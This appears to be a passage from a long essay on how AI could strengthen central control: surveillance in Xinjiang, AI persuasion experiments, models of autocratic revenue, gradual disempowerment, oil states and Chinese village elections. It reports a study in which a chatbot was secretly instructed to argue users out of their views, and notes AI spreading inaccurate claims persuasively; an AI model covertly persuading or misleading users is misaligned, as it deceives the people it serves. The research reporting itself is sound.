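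The surveillance in Xinjiang has continued and has close counterparts elsewhere. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and company records to trace digital surveillance projects in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and finds the same basic architecture in all four. That research drew on more than 300,000 purchasing records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Such records are good evidence of what officials ordered, but not of how well it works. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe repression of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims that amounts to crimes against humanity.

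The main technical change is the arrival of language models. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added the Chinese model DeepSeek to their systems, according to *The party's AI*, a study for an Australian think tank (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). One county in Gansu said its version could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Language models can also read messages and reports that simple rules can't handle, which used to require a person.

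Commercial models don't handle Uyghur and Tibetan well enough to monitor what people say in them, so the Chinese state is paying for models that can analyse public opinion in minority languages. Until now, that work has needed staff who speak those languages. Many of them probably belong to the communities they watch, which gives them more reason than most to overlook something. Replacing them with models would remove that source of leniency.

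Some claims about prediction are hard to believe. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reported from a police equipment fair in Beijing where manufacturers said their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even their core motivation. A camera could plausibly estimate a pulse, but a fast pulse has many causes, including fear of the police. Ryan and colleagues warn that sellers and officials both have reasons to exaggerate what such systems can do.

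AI suppliers can also refuse to help. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how the American company Anthropic disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, apparently aligned with the Chinese government, that had been misusing its Claude models. But a police force that runs a downloadable model such as DeepSeek on its own computers does not need the developer's continued consent.

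### Persuading people to comply

A government needs fewer police if people agree with its orders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can change minds in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI systems or human persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy in text conversations lasting about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

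| Persuader | Average shift towards the position (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, and then it did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners were poor at telling them apart. A government would therefore lose little persuasiveness by lying, at least in a single conversation.

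AI changed behaviour as well as opinions. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

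In another comparison, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. All these experiments guaranteed that people would have the conversation, whereas a chatbot that tried to influence its users secretly would first have to find a suitable moment.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested secret persuasion on 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The participants first spent four weeks getting used to a purpose-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one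 openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. A more sensitive scale based on three questions detected a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

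One reason was that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity does not fully explain the result, because people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

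These results are reassuring about a company whose customers can leave, but less so about a government. A government can force people to listen, as China's does in its political education camps, and can ban competing chatbots. However, the experiments used volunteers, so they did not test whether people ordered to listen by the police would only pretend to agree. They also do not show that someone persuaded to change their opinion on basic income could be persuaded to inform on a neighbour.

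A government can also shape opinion by leaving things out. Ryan and colleagues showed several models 200 politically sensitive images and found signs of censorship in some Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen showed these signs even when an American company hosted it. AI also does much of the work of deleting banned posts, often within seconds. Yet more than 100 job advertisements for censors show that companies still want people to make the cultural and political judgements that the software gets wrong.

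### Restricting and punishing

Once checkpoints exist, restricting people's movements takes less labour than persuading them. In Xinjiang, the IJOP and some of the checkpoints formed what Human Rights Watch called virtual fences. The authorities might stop people from leaving China, leaving their home district or entering public places, depending on how much of a threat they were thought to be. Under Mao, the state kept nearly everyone where they were registered. The new system can confine selected people while letting other workers travel to where employers need them.

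The IJOP is a police system separate from "social credit", though popular accounts often confuse the two. Social credit is a mixture of company compliance records, official blacklists and local experiments. China has no single national score that determines what each citizen may do, although popular accounts describe social credit that way. The best-known blacklist is for people who fail to pay court-ordered debts, and it can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, have given residents points for good and bad conduct. The IJOP didn't need an overall score to do harm, since a single flag could start an investigation. The scoring that Human Rights Watch highlighted in the IJOP app applied to the officials who used it.

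Punishment in Xinjiang has mostly required human staff. By credible estimates, up to a million people were in political education camps when Human Rights Watch published its analysis. They had no right to a lawyer, and guards or interrogators tortured some of them. Elsewhere in China, AI is taking over parts of the process. Ryan and colleagues describe a system in Shanghai that compiles and reviews evidence for prosecutors and can recommend a sentence, using a model that defence lawyers cannot examine. In 2019, the South China Morning Post reported that Yancheng Prison was installing a system to track inmates around the clock and write a daily report on each. By August 2023, according to state media, China had more than 100 "smart prisons".

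Courts elsewhere use AI for ordinary reasons, as in Brazil, where they have developed or adopted more than 140 programs to help with a huge backlog. The danger in China is that the ruling party controls the courts that use such tools. China's Supreme People's Court has said that AI will only assist and never decide cases. But a judge who merely approves AI recommendations may no longer study a case closely enough to find a reason to reject them.

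### Whether it reduces protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful study of whether police AI works. It matches 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local police forces buying facial-recognition services. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

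This makes it hard to measure whether the purchases worked. Areas with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police cannot choose. They worked out which combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere in China tended to go with local unrest, and then checked whether the same conditions produced less of it where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

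unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI),

where "weather" means how favourable the conditions were to unrest and "AI" means the amount the police had bought by the previous quarter. The estimate for b was 0.92 and for c it was −0.23. In an area with average police AI, favourable conditions therefore had an effect of 0.92. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the effect was 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or about a quarter less.

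AI bought by other branches of local government made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect wasn't simply due to modern or competent administration. Cameras alone made no clear difference either, but cameras with facial recognition roughly halved the effect of favourable conditions. Police forces also hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and more of the recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is some of the best evidence that AI can replace human enforcers, although fewer recruits doesn't necessarily mean a smaller force.

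The main result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version of the calculation, though it passed in versions that adjusted for population. Nobody controlled the weather, but police forces chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The findings cover facial recognition before 2020, so they can't show how language models affect protest.

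Newer research mostly describes what the police have bought, but the "White Paper" protests of late 2022 give a rough idea of the limits of surveillance. It did not stop people in many Chinese cities from protesting against Covid lockdowns. Within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, though the spread of the virus and the economic cost also influenced that decision. According to Ryan and colleagues, the police tracked down even some protesters who had covered their faces, and visited them at home to warn them. If people expect such visits, fewer may join next time, and a fall in protest would then not show whether their lives had improved.

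### Why control remains incomplete

Monitoring a whole population requires records that can be combined, and often they could not be. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined some 76,000 official purchasing notices and found that coordination between surveillance systems was partial at best. The IJOP app let officers report that a missing person had left Xinjiang. Officers should not have needed to investigate this if the app had been connected to police systems elsewhere in China. Language models may make incompatible records easier to combine, but they cannot recover information that was never recorded.

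Fear also makes the records less informative. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance in their communications. A loyal citizen and a frightened opponent may send equally bland messages, and analysing those messages will not show which person is which.

Officials' own interests distort the information further. An officer whose score depends on completing investigations has reason to rush them and report whatever his superiors expect. A police chief who has spent millions on a prediction system is unlikely to announce that it doesn't work. Loyal AI would not have these motives, but the principal-agent problem remains as long as people buy the systems and enter the data.

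The cost of labour may be the limit that AI weakens most. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) discusses a Chinese law that came into force in 2026 and forbids parents to teach their children ideas that the state considers harmful to ethnic unity. The paper argues that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce such a broad law. If the state had microphones in people's homes or access to their phones, software could listen to every family, which officials could never have done. People would still have to decide what to do with parents who were caught breaking the law.

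Law limits control only if courts can enforce it against the government. Human Rights Watch judged that many of the practices in Xinjiang appeared to break Chinese law, but people there had no independent court. The European Union has banned some of the same practices in advance. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited governments and companies from using AI to score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city may not move a family down the housing list because the father jaywalks. A bank may still consider someone's repayment record when deciding on a loan, because the Act allows lawful assessments made for a specific purpose.

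The act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but the police may use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. It generally bars the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack and finding suspects in serious crimes. The act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security or defence. A government with bad intentions could abuse that exemption by presenting its surveillance as a security measure, much as the Chinese authorities justify their surveillance of Xinjiang as a defence against terrorism.

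## Why the centre might neglect people's welfare

The Chinese authorities aim their surveillance in Xinjiang at people they intend to control or punish. A centre can also neglect people's welfare without any such intention. Helping them may be expensive, the centre may be unable to tell how they are doing, or nothing it wants may depend on them.

A ministry that runs all of a country's care homes could neglect residents even if nobody in it dislikes old people. It might close a home on a remote island because the home costs three times as much per resident as one in the capital. If inspectors score the other homes on how many residents fall, because falls are easy to count, staff might learn to keep people in their chairs. When money runs short, the government might cut care homes before ports, because the ports earn the revenue that pays the army.

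AI might make the island care home cheap enough to keep open. It might also detect that residents are lonely or bored, which inspectors never measured. But it gives the government no reason to put care homes before ports. A government that cuts care homes first is acting on its priorities, not making a mistake that a well-meaning planner would want to correct. So whether to expect neglect depends mostly on whether the centre needs people to do well for its own success.

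### The bandit who settles down

Even a completely selfish ruler may have reasons to treat people tolerably. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares two kinds of thief. Roving bandits take everything they find, since anything they leave will go to the next gang. Villagers then stop growing more than they can hide, and soon there is little to steal.

A stationary bandit settles in one place, drives off the other gangs and takes a regular share of what the villagers produce as a tax. He gains when they produce more, so he keeps the peace and may even build a road. Olson called this stake in the prosperity of the whole territory an encompassing interest.

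The bandit's restraint depends on how long he expects to last. Suppose a mill is worth £100 and pays £10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects another 20 years in power will collect £200 by leaving it with its owner. If he expects a coup within five years, he would collect at most £50, so he does better to seize the mill. *An Olsonian puzzle*, a blog post on Olson's theory, notes that the theory implies secure autocrats should tax less than insecure ones. Olson expected democratic majorities to tax less still, because their members earn some of the income they are taxing.

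### How much a selfish ruler would take

A small model shows how the bandit's restraint could disappear. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real country. Let t be the share of output that the centre takes from people, and let θ (theta) measure how far output depends on their willing work. Output is

1 − θt,

so it is 1 when the centre takes nothing, and it falls as people lose their reason to work. The centre's revenue is its share multiplied by output:

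revenue = t × (1 − θt).

Taking a little more adds 1 − 2θt to revenue for each unit of increase in t. Revenue is therefore highest when 1 − 2θt = 0, which gives

t = 1/(2θ),

except that t cannot exceed 1.

| Dependence on willing work (θ) | Share taken (t) | Output | Centre's revenue | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
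| 0.25 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

As θ falls from 1 to 0.5, output stays the same while people's income drops from 0.25 to zero. An economist who tracked only total output would not notice this loss. If θ falls further, output grows and people still get nothing.

A little benevolence changes this less than one might hope. Suppose the centre values £1 in people's hands as much as 50p in its own. With that same level of concern, it takes nothing in tax when θ is 1, half when θ is 0.5, and everything once θ falls to a third.

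Two quite different developments could lower θ. Machines could do the work, or surveillance could make people work whether they are willing or not.

The model covers a single year, so it ignores how long the ruler expects to last, which was central to Olson's argument. A ruler who still wants people's labour next year has to leave them enough to survive. The model also omits elections, revolts and emigration, as well as schools and roads that would make people more productive. It assumes that people's effort falls in a straight line as the centre takes more, which is unlikely.

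Olson's argument also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the argument treats the stationary bandit as close to a profit-maximiser, and that Stalin and Mao were not. Both held power for decades, which on Olson's account should have made them careful with their subjects. A ruler who wants to impose an ideology or destroy enemies may harm his subjects even when doing so reduces his revenue.

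### Whose support a ruler needs

Rulers need supporters as well as revenue. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues developed, assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

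Suppose a leader has £100 million to spend on keeping support. If he depends on 1,000 generals and officials, he can give each of them £100,000. If he depends on 10 million voters, the same money comes to £10 each, and he would gain more support by spending it on a vaccination programme that each of them values at £50. His character is the same in both cases, but public health is a good use of his money only when he depends on the voters.

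A leader can also pay supporters less when they are easy to replace. A general who knows that a hundred other officers would gladly take his job will stay loyal for a smaller bribe. By doing the work of most officials and police, AI could reduce both the size of the coalition a leader needs and the bargaining power of its members.

However, a large coalition does not protect everyone. A leader who needs 51 per cent of the voters can neglect the other 49 per cent, and can even more safely neglect people without a vote, such as children and foreigners.

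Olson's theory and selectorate theory both describe popular leverage, the power people have over rulers who need their labour, taxes, votes or military service. They differ on what happens when one kind of leverage fails. In the small model, people whose work no longer matters get nothing, whereas in selectorate theory they may still do well if the leader needs their votes.

### What happens if AI does the work

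Several writers have argued that AI will remove most of this leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose it gradually, without a coup or an AI rebellion, as companies and ministries replace them with AI. Each decision to do so could be sensible, because organisations that refused would fall behind their rivals.

People influence the economy and the state deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without trying may matter more. States built schools partly because they needed skilled workers and capable soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, according to the paper, autocrats' investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later. No modern society has run without human labour, so it is easy to overlook how much influence this dependence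 gives people.

The paper describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but they no longer have much say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment is clearly a neglect of people's welfare. Philosophers disagree about whether a comfortable life without any political influence is a good one.

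An obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that, although this would let people escape poverty, it would make them dependent on a state that no longer relies on them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. If AI does the work, the financial reason disappears. Schools could then lose funding for human teachers even if parents still wanted them, because much of the money comes from governments that expect educated people to pay more tax. This is Drago and Laine's answer to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers for their children.

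This argument is right about the Treasury's motives but leaves out the voters'. Parents who can vote out a government that closes schools have leverage over it, whether or not schooling pays financially. The argument is therefore strongest for dictatorships. To apply to democracies, it must also explain why voters would lose that leverage.

Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, attributes the spread of democracy partly to industrialisation, which made democracy less threatening to the rich and made resisting it riskier. When wealth was land, poor farmers could demand that the government break up the great estates. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from schools for the poor, and they had reason to worry about crowds in cities and conscripts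 with guns.

Automation would reverse both changes. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few lived on investments, voters would have strong reasons to demand redistribution, and the rich would gain nothing from an educated public. Strikes would be pointless and machines could put down riots. Garfinkel admits that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm. His simpler reason for doubting that democracy will last is that it has been common for about 200 of the 5,000 years that states have existed.

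Elections might also continue but decide less. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to extreme power concentration, described such a scenario to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. Parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best state handouts wins, while a small group settles foreign policy and investment out of public view. Voters lose influence but still receive their handouts, and they would fall into poverty later if the small group decided that the handouts cost too much.

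All these arguments assume that AI will replace nearly all human labour. If it replaces only half, the people who do the rest may still have plenty of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, through many waves of automation.

### Oil states with and without clinics

Oil-funded governments are the closest historical test of how rulers treat people whose work they don't need. A few thousand workers and some foreign engineers can produce most of a country's revenue, so the ruler has little financial reason to care whether everyone else is healthy or can read.

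The size of a ruler's independent income does not determine how he treats people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage kept the oil money.

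Oman's government had not always been generous. After oil was discovered in the 1960s, Sultan Said kept the money from his subjects. In 1968 he budgeted 75 per cent of spending for defence, 1.3 per cent for health and 0.8 per cent for education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it had educated the people there.

Meanwhile, left-wing rebels in the southern region of Dhofar were gaining ground, and their main complaint was that the country stayed poor while its oil income grew. When a second group began attacks in the Omani heartland in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. Within days, Qaboos ordered new schools and clinics. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. The oil money also allowed him to keep increasing military spending.

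Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil rulers share their wealth when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. They compared countries around the world that faced such a threat with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. In oil states, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after the threat began. Results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements did not have this effect, probably because better clinics do little to satisfy people who want their own country. Threats to the central government also had no consistent effect in countries without oil, whose rulers could less easily afford both soldiers and schools.

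If this is correct, people have less reason to expect generosity from rulers who have AI. Qaboos built clinics because he feared a revolution, and automated enforcement could remove that fear for future rulers. Drago and Laine expect this to happen. They argue that a state with AI could spot nearly all serious threats in advance, and that rulers who make concessions under pressure can later withdraw them all.

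Oman's history counts against the second point. The army had defeated the rebels by 1976, yet child mortality kept falling for more than 30 years. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. If so, rulers keep the programmes partly because they still have some fear of the public. Alternatively, Qaboos may have cared about people's welfare. In 1966, four years before he took power, he was complaining in private that his father ignored the people's demands.

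Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms people. Most studies find that oil states have worse health and schooling than other countries with the same income per person. But oil inflates that income, so these studies compare a country like Oman with countries that were rich for other reasons. The fair comparison is with the same country without oil, which would probably have been much poorer. Eibl and Hertog cite a few studies that try to avoid this bias, and those studies find that resource wealth improves health and education.

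Norway offers the most reason for optimism. *The Intelligence Curse* puts its oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, so its people already had the leverage to claim a share. Similarly, a country that sets up rules for sharing AI wealth while its workers can still strike may be in a stronger position than one that waits.

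### Village elections in China

Rulers have also needed people's knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2022) examines why a one-party state let villagers elect their own leaders, and why those leaders later lost much of their power.

In the 1980s China had around 700,000 village governments, and the central government could not tell which officials were working and which were stealing. Peng Zhen, a senior politician who favoured elections, said the state could not supervise these officials, "not even if we had 48 hours a day". The villagers could, because they knew whether the village head had mended the irrigation ditch and whose cousin was renting the common land, and letting them vote him out cost the state almost nothing.

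The researchers collected records from 217 villages from 1986 to 2005. Provinces introduced elections at different times in different villages, for reasons that seem unrelated to how well each village was doing, so the researchers could compare villages that already had elections with those that did not yet have them.

| Outcome | Effect of introducing elections | Average across the villages |
|---|---|---|
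| Village-funded spending on roads, schools and other public goods | +166,040 yuan a year | 94,600 yuan a year |
| Village land rented to businesses, a common source of corruption | −61.6 mu (about 4 hectares) | 111 mu |
| Exemptions from the One Child Policy | about 1 more per village every ten years | about 1 every two years |
| Chance in a given year that higher authorities take village land | −1.3 percentage points | 2% |

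The two results on land fell just short of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, but the four results together were very unlikely to be due to chance. Elected leaders did more of what villagers wanted and less of what Beijing ordered. For the state, the exemptions and the protected land were the drawback of having villagers watch the officials.

By the early 2000s the state was much richer and could afford to monitor the villages itself. It never abolished village elections, but the counties, which supervise the villages, began to approve village spending, send officials to spend a day or two a week there, and place university graduates in villages for three years. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues found that elected leaders lost more authority where county revenue had grown faster relative to the local economy. When revenue rose by one standard deviation, the number of important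 decisions that the elected leader could sign alone fell by 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was about a third smaller in villages one standard deviation further from the county seat, where supervision cost more.

The evidence on the decline is weaker than the evidence on the introduction, because revenue is an indirect measure of a county's ability to supervise, and counties with growing revenue may have differed in other ways. The pattern still held when the researchers controlled for the county's size and wealth and its party secretary's career hopes.

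It also does not show that villagers became worse off. While village leaders were losing power, central spending on rural schools rose more than sevenfold in a decade. Villagers may well have gained better schools and lost their best way to resist land seizures. A government that values rural education can provide it without elections, but villagers then depend on the government continuing to value it.

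The study suggests that local knowledge may not give people lasting leverage. In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) hope that tacit knowledge will keep people relevant, because so little of it appears in the data used to train AI models. Chinese villagers held real authority for about 15 years because they had knowledge that the state needed. Their authority shrank once the state could get that knowledge by sending graduates to live in villages, and AI is likely to be a much cheaper way to get it.

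### Why a powerful centre might still look after people

The strongest reply is that generosity could cost the ruler very little. Suppose AI makes an economy 100 times as productive, and the ruler gives away 1 per cent of what it produces. People would then share as much as the whole economy produces today. The worked model leaves out this effect because, in it, the ruler's billionth pound is worth as much to him as his first. Most people value extra money less as they get richer, and a ruler who already has everything he can use might give away a great deal without noticing.

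A ruler who cares about people at least slightly would spend money on their welfare once he ran out of uses he prefers. He would never reach that point if he wanted something without limit, such as military superiority over a rival who is also spending everything. Cheap manufactured goods would also help people little if data centres and solar farms had pushed up the price of land.

Many rulers and company founders do care about people, or at least about how people will remember them. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that someone takes power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race to build AI, and then uses that power well. It also points out that much repression comes from fear. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no practical reason to torture dissidents or ban newspapers, though he might still do so from spite or fanaticism. 80,000 Hours does not find these arguments especially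 compelling, partly because people who seize power are likely to have other bad traits.

Good intentions at the start are also not enough, because they have to last through decades in which nobody can object and then pass to a successor. Concern for reputation is more reliable while customers can leave and journalists can publish, because a company then loses money when it treats people badly. A centre that controls what everyone reads has much less reason to worry about its reputation.

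One argument for concentrated power is that it would benefit people even under an unexceptional ruler. A single AI developer would have no competitors to tempt it to skimp on safety. If one country dominated the world, great powers could not go to war, and fewer groups would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. These benefits are serious, since a war or an engineered plague could do more harm than a mediocre dictator. But they would justify central rule only if regulation, treaties and technical safeguards could not achieve much the same. 80,000 Hours also notes that the struggle to become the dominant power might cause war and recklessness about safety.

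Competition between countries or companies can also protect people, because one that neglects its residents or customers will lose them to a rival. In the worked model, the possibility of leaving would cap t at whatever share the neighbouring country takes. This protection lasts only while people have somewhere to go that will accept them. Many countries now admit immigrants for their work. If that work lost its value, admitting a refugee from a neglectful state would only cost the host country money, and a company would gain nothing by attracting a customer with no income.

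Competition can even work against people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by McInnes and colleagues on how technology shapes states. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield and their societies. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and economic inequality fell as power spread. Rivalry between states rewarded those that made the best use of the available weapons, which helped ordinary people when winning required a large army.

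Welfare states are the best evidence that governments do not support people only for their economic usefulness. Rich democracies support millions of pensioners who will never work again, along with people whose disabilities prevent them from working. On a strict reading, the intelligence curse predicts that governments would have abandoned these people. They have not, because pensioners vote, workers expect to grow old and most people think abandoning them would be wrong. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, similarly expects that growth and the ability of democratic governments to respond will soften the effects of AI on workers.

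This holds as long as votes decide who governs and courts can make the government pay what it legally owes. It would be less certain to hold if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position. Workers' taxes fund today's pensions, and workers have leverage of their own. With no workers, the money would have to come from the owners of AI, who would have the means to lobby against paying it.

Finally, AI systems may refuse harmful orders. An army can replace one officer who refuses, but if every copy of a model were trained to refuse, the whole force would do so at once. 80,000 Hours lists training AI to follow the law and auditing models for tampering with their loyalties among the most promising areas of work. Such refusals would protect people only if the ruler could not retrain the system or switch to a more obedient one.

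AI systems that can refuse orders protect people better against malice than against neglect. A system might refuse to fire on a crowd, but it would have much less reason to refuse to prepare a budget that moves 2 per cent of clinics' funding to data centres, since governments make legal transfers like this all the time. After 20 such budgets in a row, each taking 2 per cent of what remained, the clinics would have lost about a third of their funding, even though no single order looked harmful.

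### How likely neglect is

Few published estimates exist, and none measures the chance that the centre would neglect people's welfare. 80,000 Hours judges the chance of extreme power concentration high enough to be very concerning, but gives no percentage. It does cite a survey in which AI researchers put a 50 per cent chance on AI being able to do all human tasks by 2047. That would remove one source of people's leverage, the need for their labour. The survey figure does not cover votes, or what the owners of the AI would then do.

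A reader's comment on *Is democracy a fad?* quotes Garfinkel's prediction of a roughly 80 per cent chance that, in a thousand years and under certain conditions, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today. The reader thought an estimate nearer to 50 per cent would be wiser until somebody had counted how often centuries-long social trends reverse. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database that would help to answer this.

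None of these figures measures neglect. A country without democracy can still provide healthcare, as parts of the Gulf do, and a democracy can neglect a minority for generations. Forecasting neglect would require direct questions about people's lives, such as whether the life expectancy or real income of the poorer half of a country will fall over ten years in which its output per person doubles.

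## How central errors spread and persist

A centre that sincerely wants people to live well can still do them great harm if it acts on a mistaken belief and has no good way of discovering the mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing can fail because the information is distorted, too coarse or out of date. For example, a thermostat above an oven picks up heat from cooking and leaves the other rooms cold, even if the boiler works well.

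Governments learn about their countries mostly from people, who have their own reasons for passing on some things and not others.

### Reports that please

In 1958, after attacking colleagues who had urged caution, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. Local officials understood what he wanted to hear. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how they competed to report higher crop yields. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield, equivalent to 15 tonnes a hectare, and by late September the highest claim was 64 tonnes. For rice, which today yields an average of around 7 tonnes a hectare in China, the claims rose from 24 tonnes in July to about 450 in September.

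The provinces' own totals were less absurd, but all 22 provinces in the data overstated their 1958 grain output, Jilin by 13 per cent, Sichuan by 100 per cent and Shandong by 308 per cent. A planner who knew that officials exaggerate could have discounted their figures, but would have needed a different discount for each province. Halving every report would have left Shandong's figure at twice its real harvest and Jilin's at little more than half.

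Beijing also had little to check the reports against. The state had closed the grain markets, so officials could not detect a shortage from rising prices. The press celebrated the reported record harvests, and local officials stage-managed leaders' visits. Mao and his colleagues began to worry about what to do with the supposed surplus, and Mao proposed sowing less grain. Partly for that reason, the area under grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. That year, with people already starving, China's net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s.

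Ordinary people also distort information when they profess views they do not hold because their real ones would get them into trouble. The economist Timur Kuran calls this "preference falsification". *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) notes that it can mislead rulers about how much discontent there is. It can also mislead the discontented. If 80 villagers out of 100 hate a policy and only two admit it, each of the other 78 may think he is nearly alone. Such a village can look content for years and then turn on the government within a week.

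### Targets that replace what they measured

Accurate figures can also mislead a centre. According to Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A count of poor rural families may be a decent guide to welfare as long as nobody gains from changing the count without making families less poor.

Suppose a county can spend its budget either on irrigation that would lift ten families out of poverty, or on moving thirty families into city flats where they have no work. The move takes all thirty off the register of rural poverty. If promotion depends on the register, officials will build the flats, without anyone lying or the register being wrong.

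Something similar happened in China's campaign against rural poverty. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes officials who pushed people out of their rural homes and into urban apartments to improve the statistics. Some of those people then fell back into poverty, and President Xi Jinping came to doubt whether "uniform quantitative targets" were the right approach. Beijing had earlier spent decades rewarding local officials for economic growth, which gave them little reason to deal with pollution, debt or corruption. Under the "zero Covid" policy, infections stayed low for a long time, but lockdowns left some people without enough to eat.

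The centre can add measures, such as how many resettled families have work a year later. This helps, but officials can learn to game the new figure too. Companies and hospitals also game their targets, but a single national target also leads every county to neglect the same things at the same time.

### One mistake for everyone

Suppose a farming policy has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If 100 districts each choose their own policy, and their mistakes are unrelated, about five will fail. If the centre chooses one policy for all of them, the expected number of failures is still five, but either every district fails or none does.

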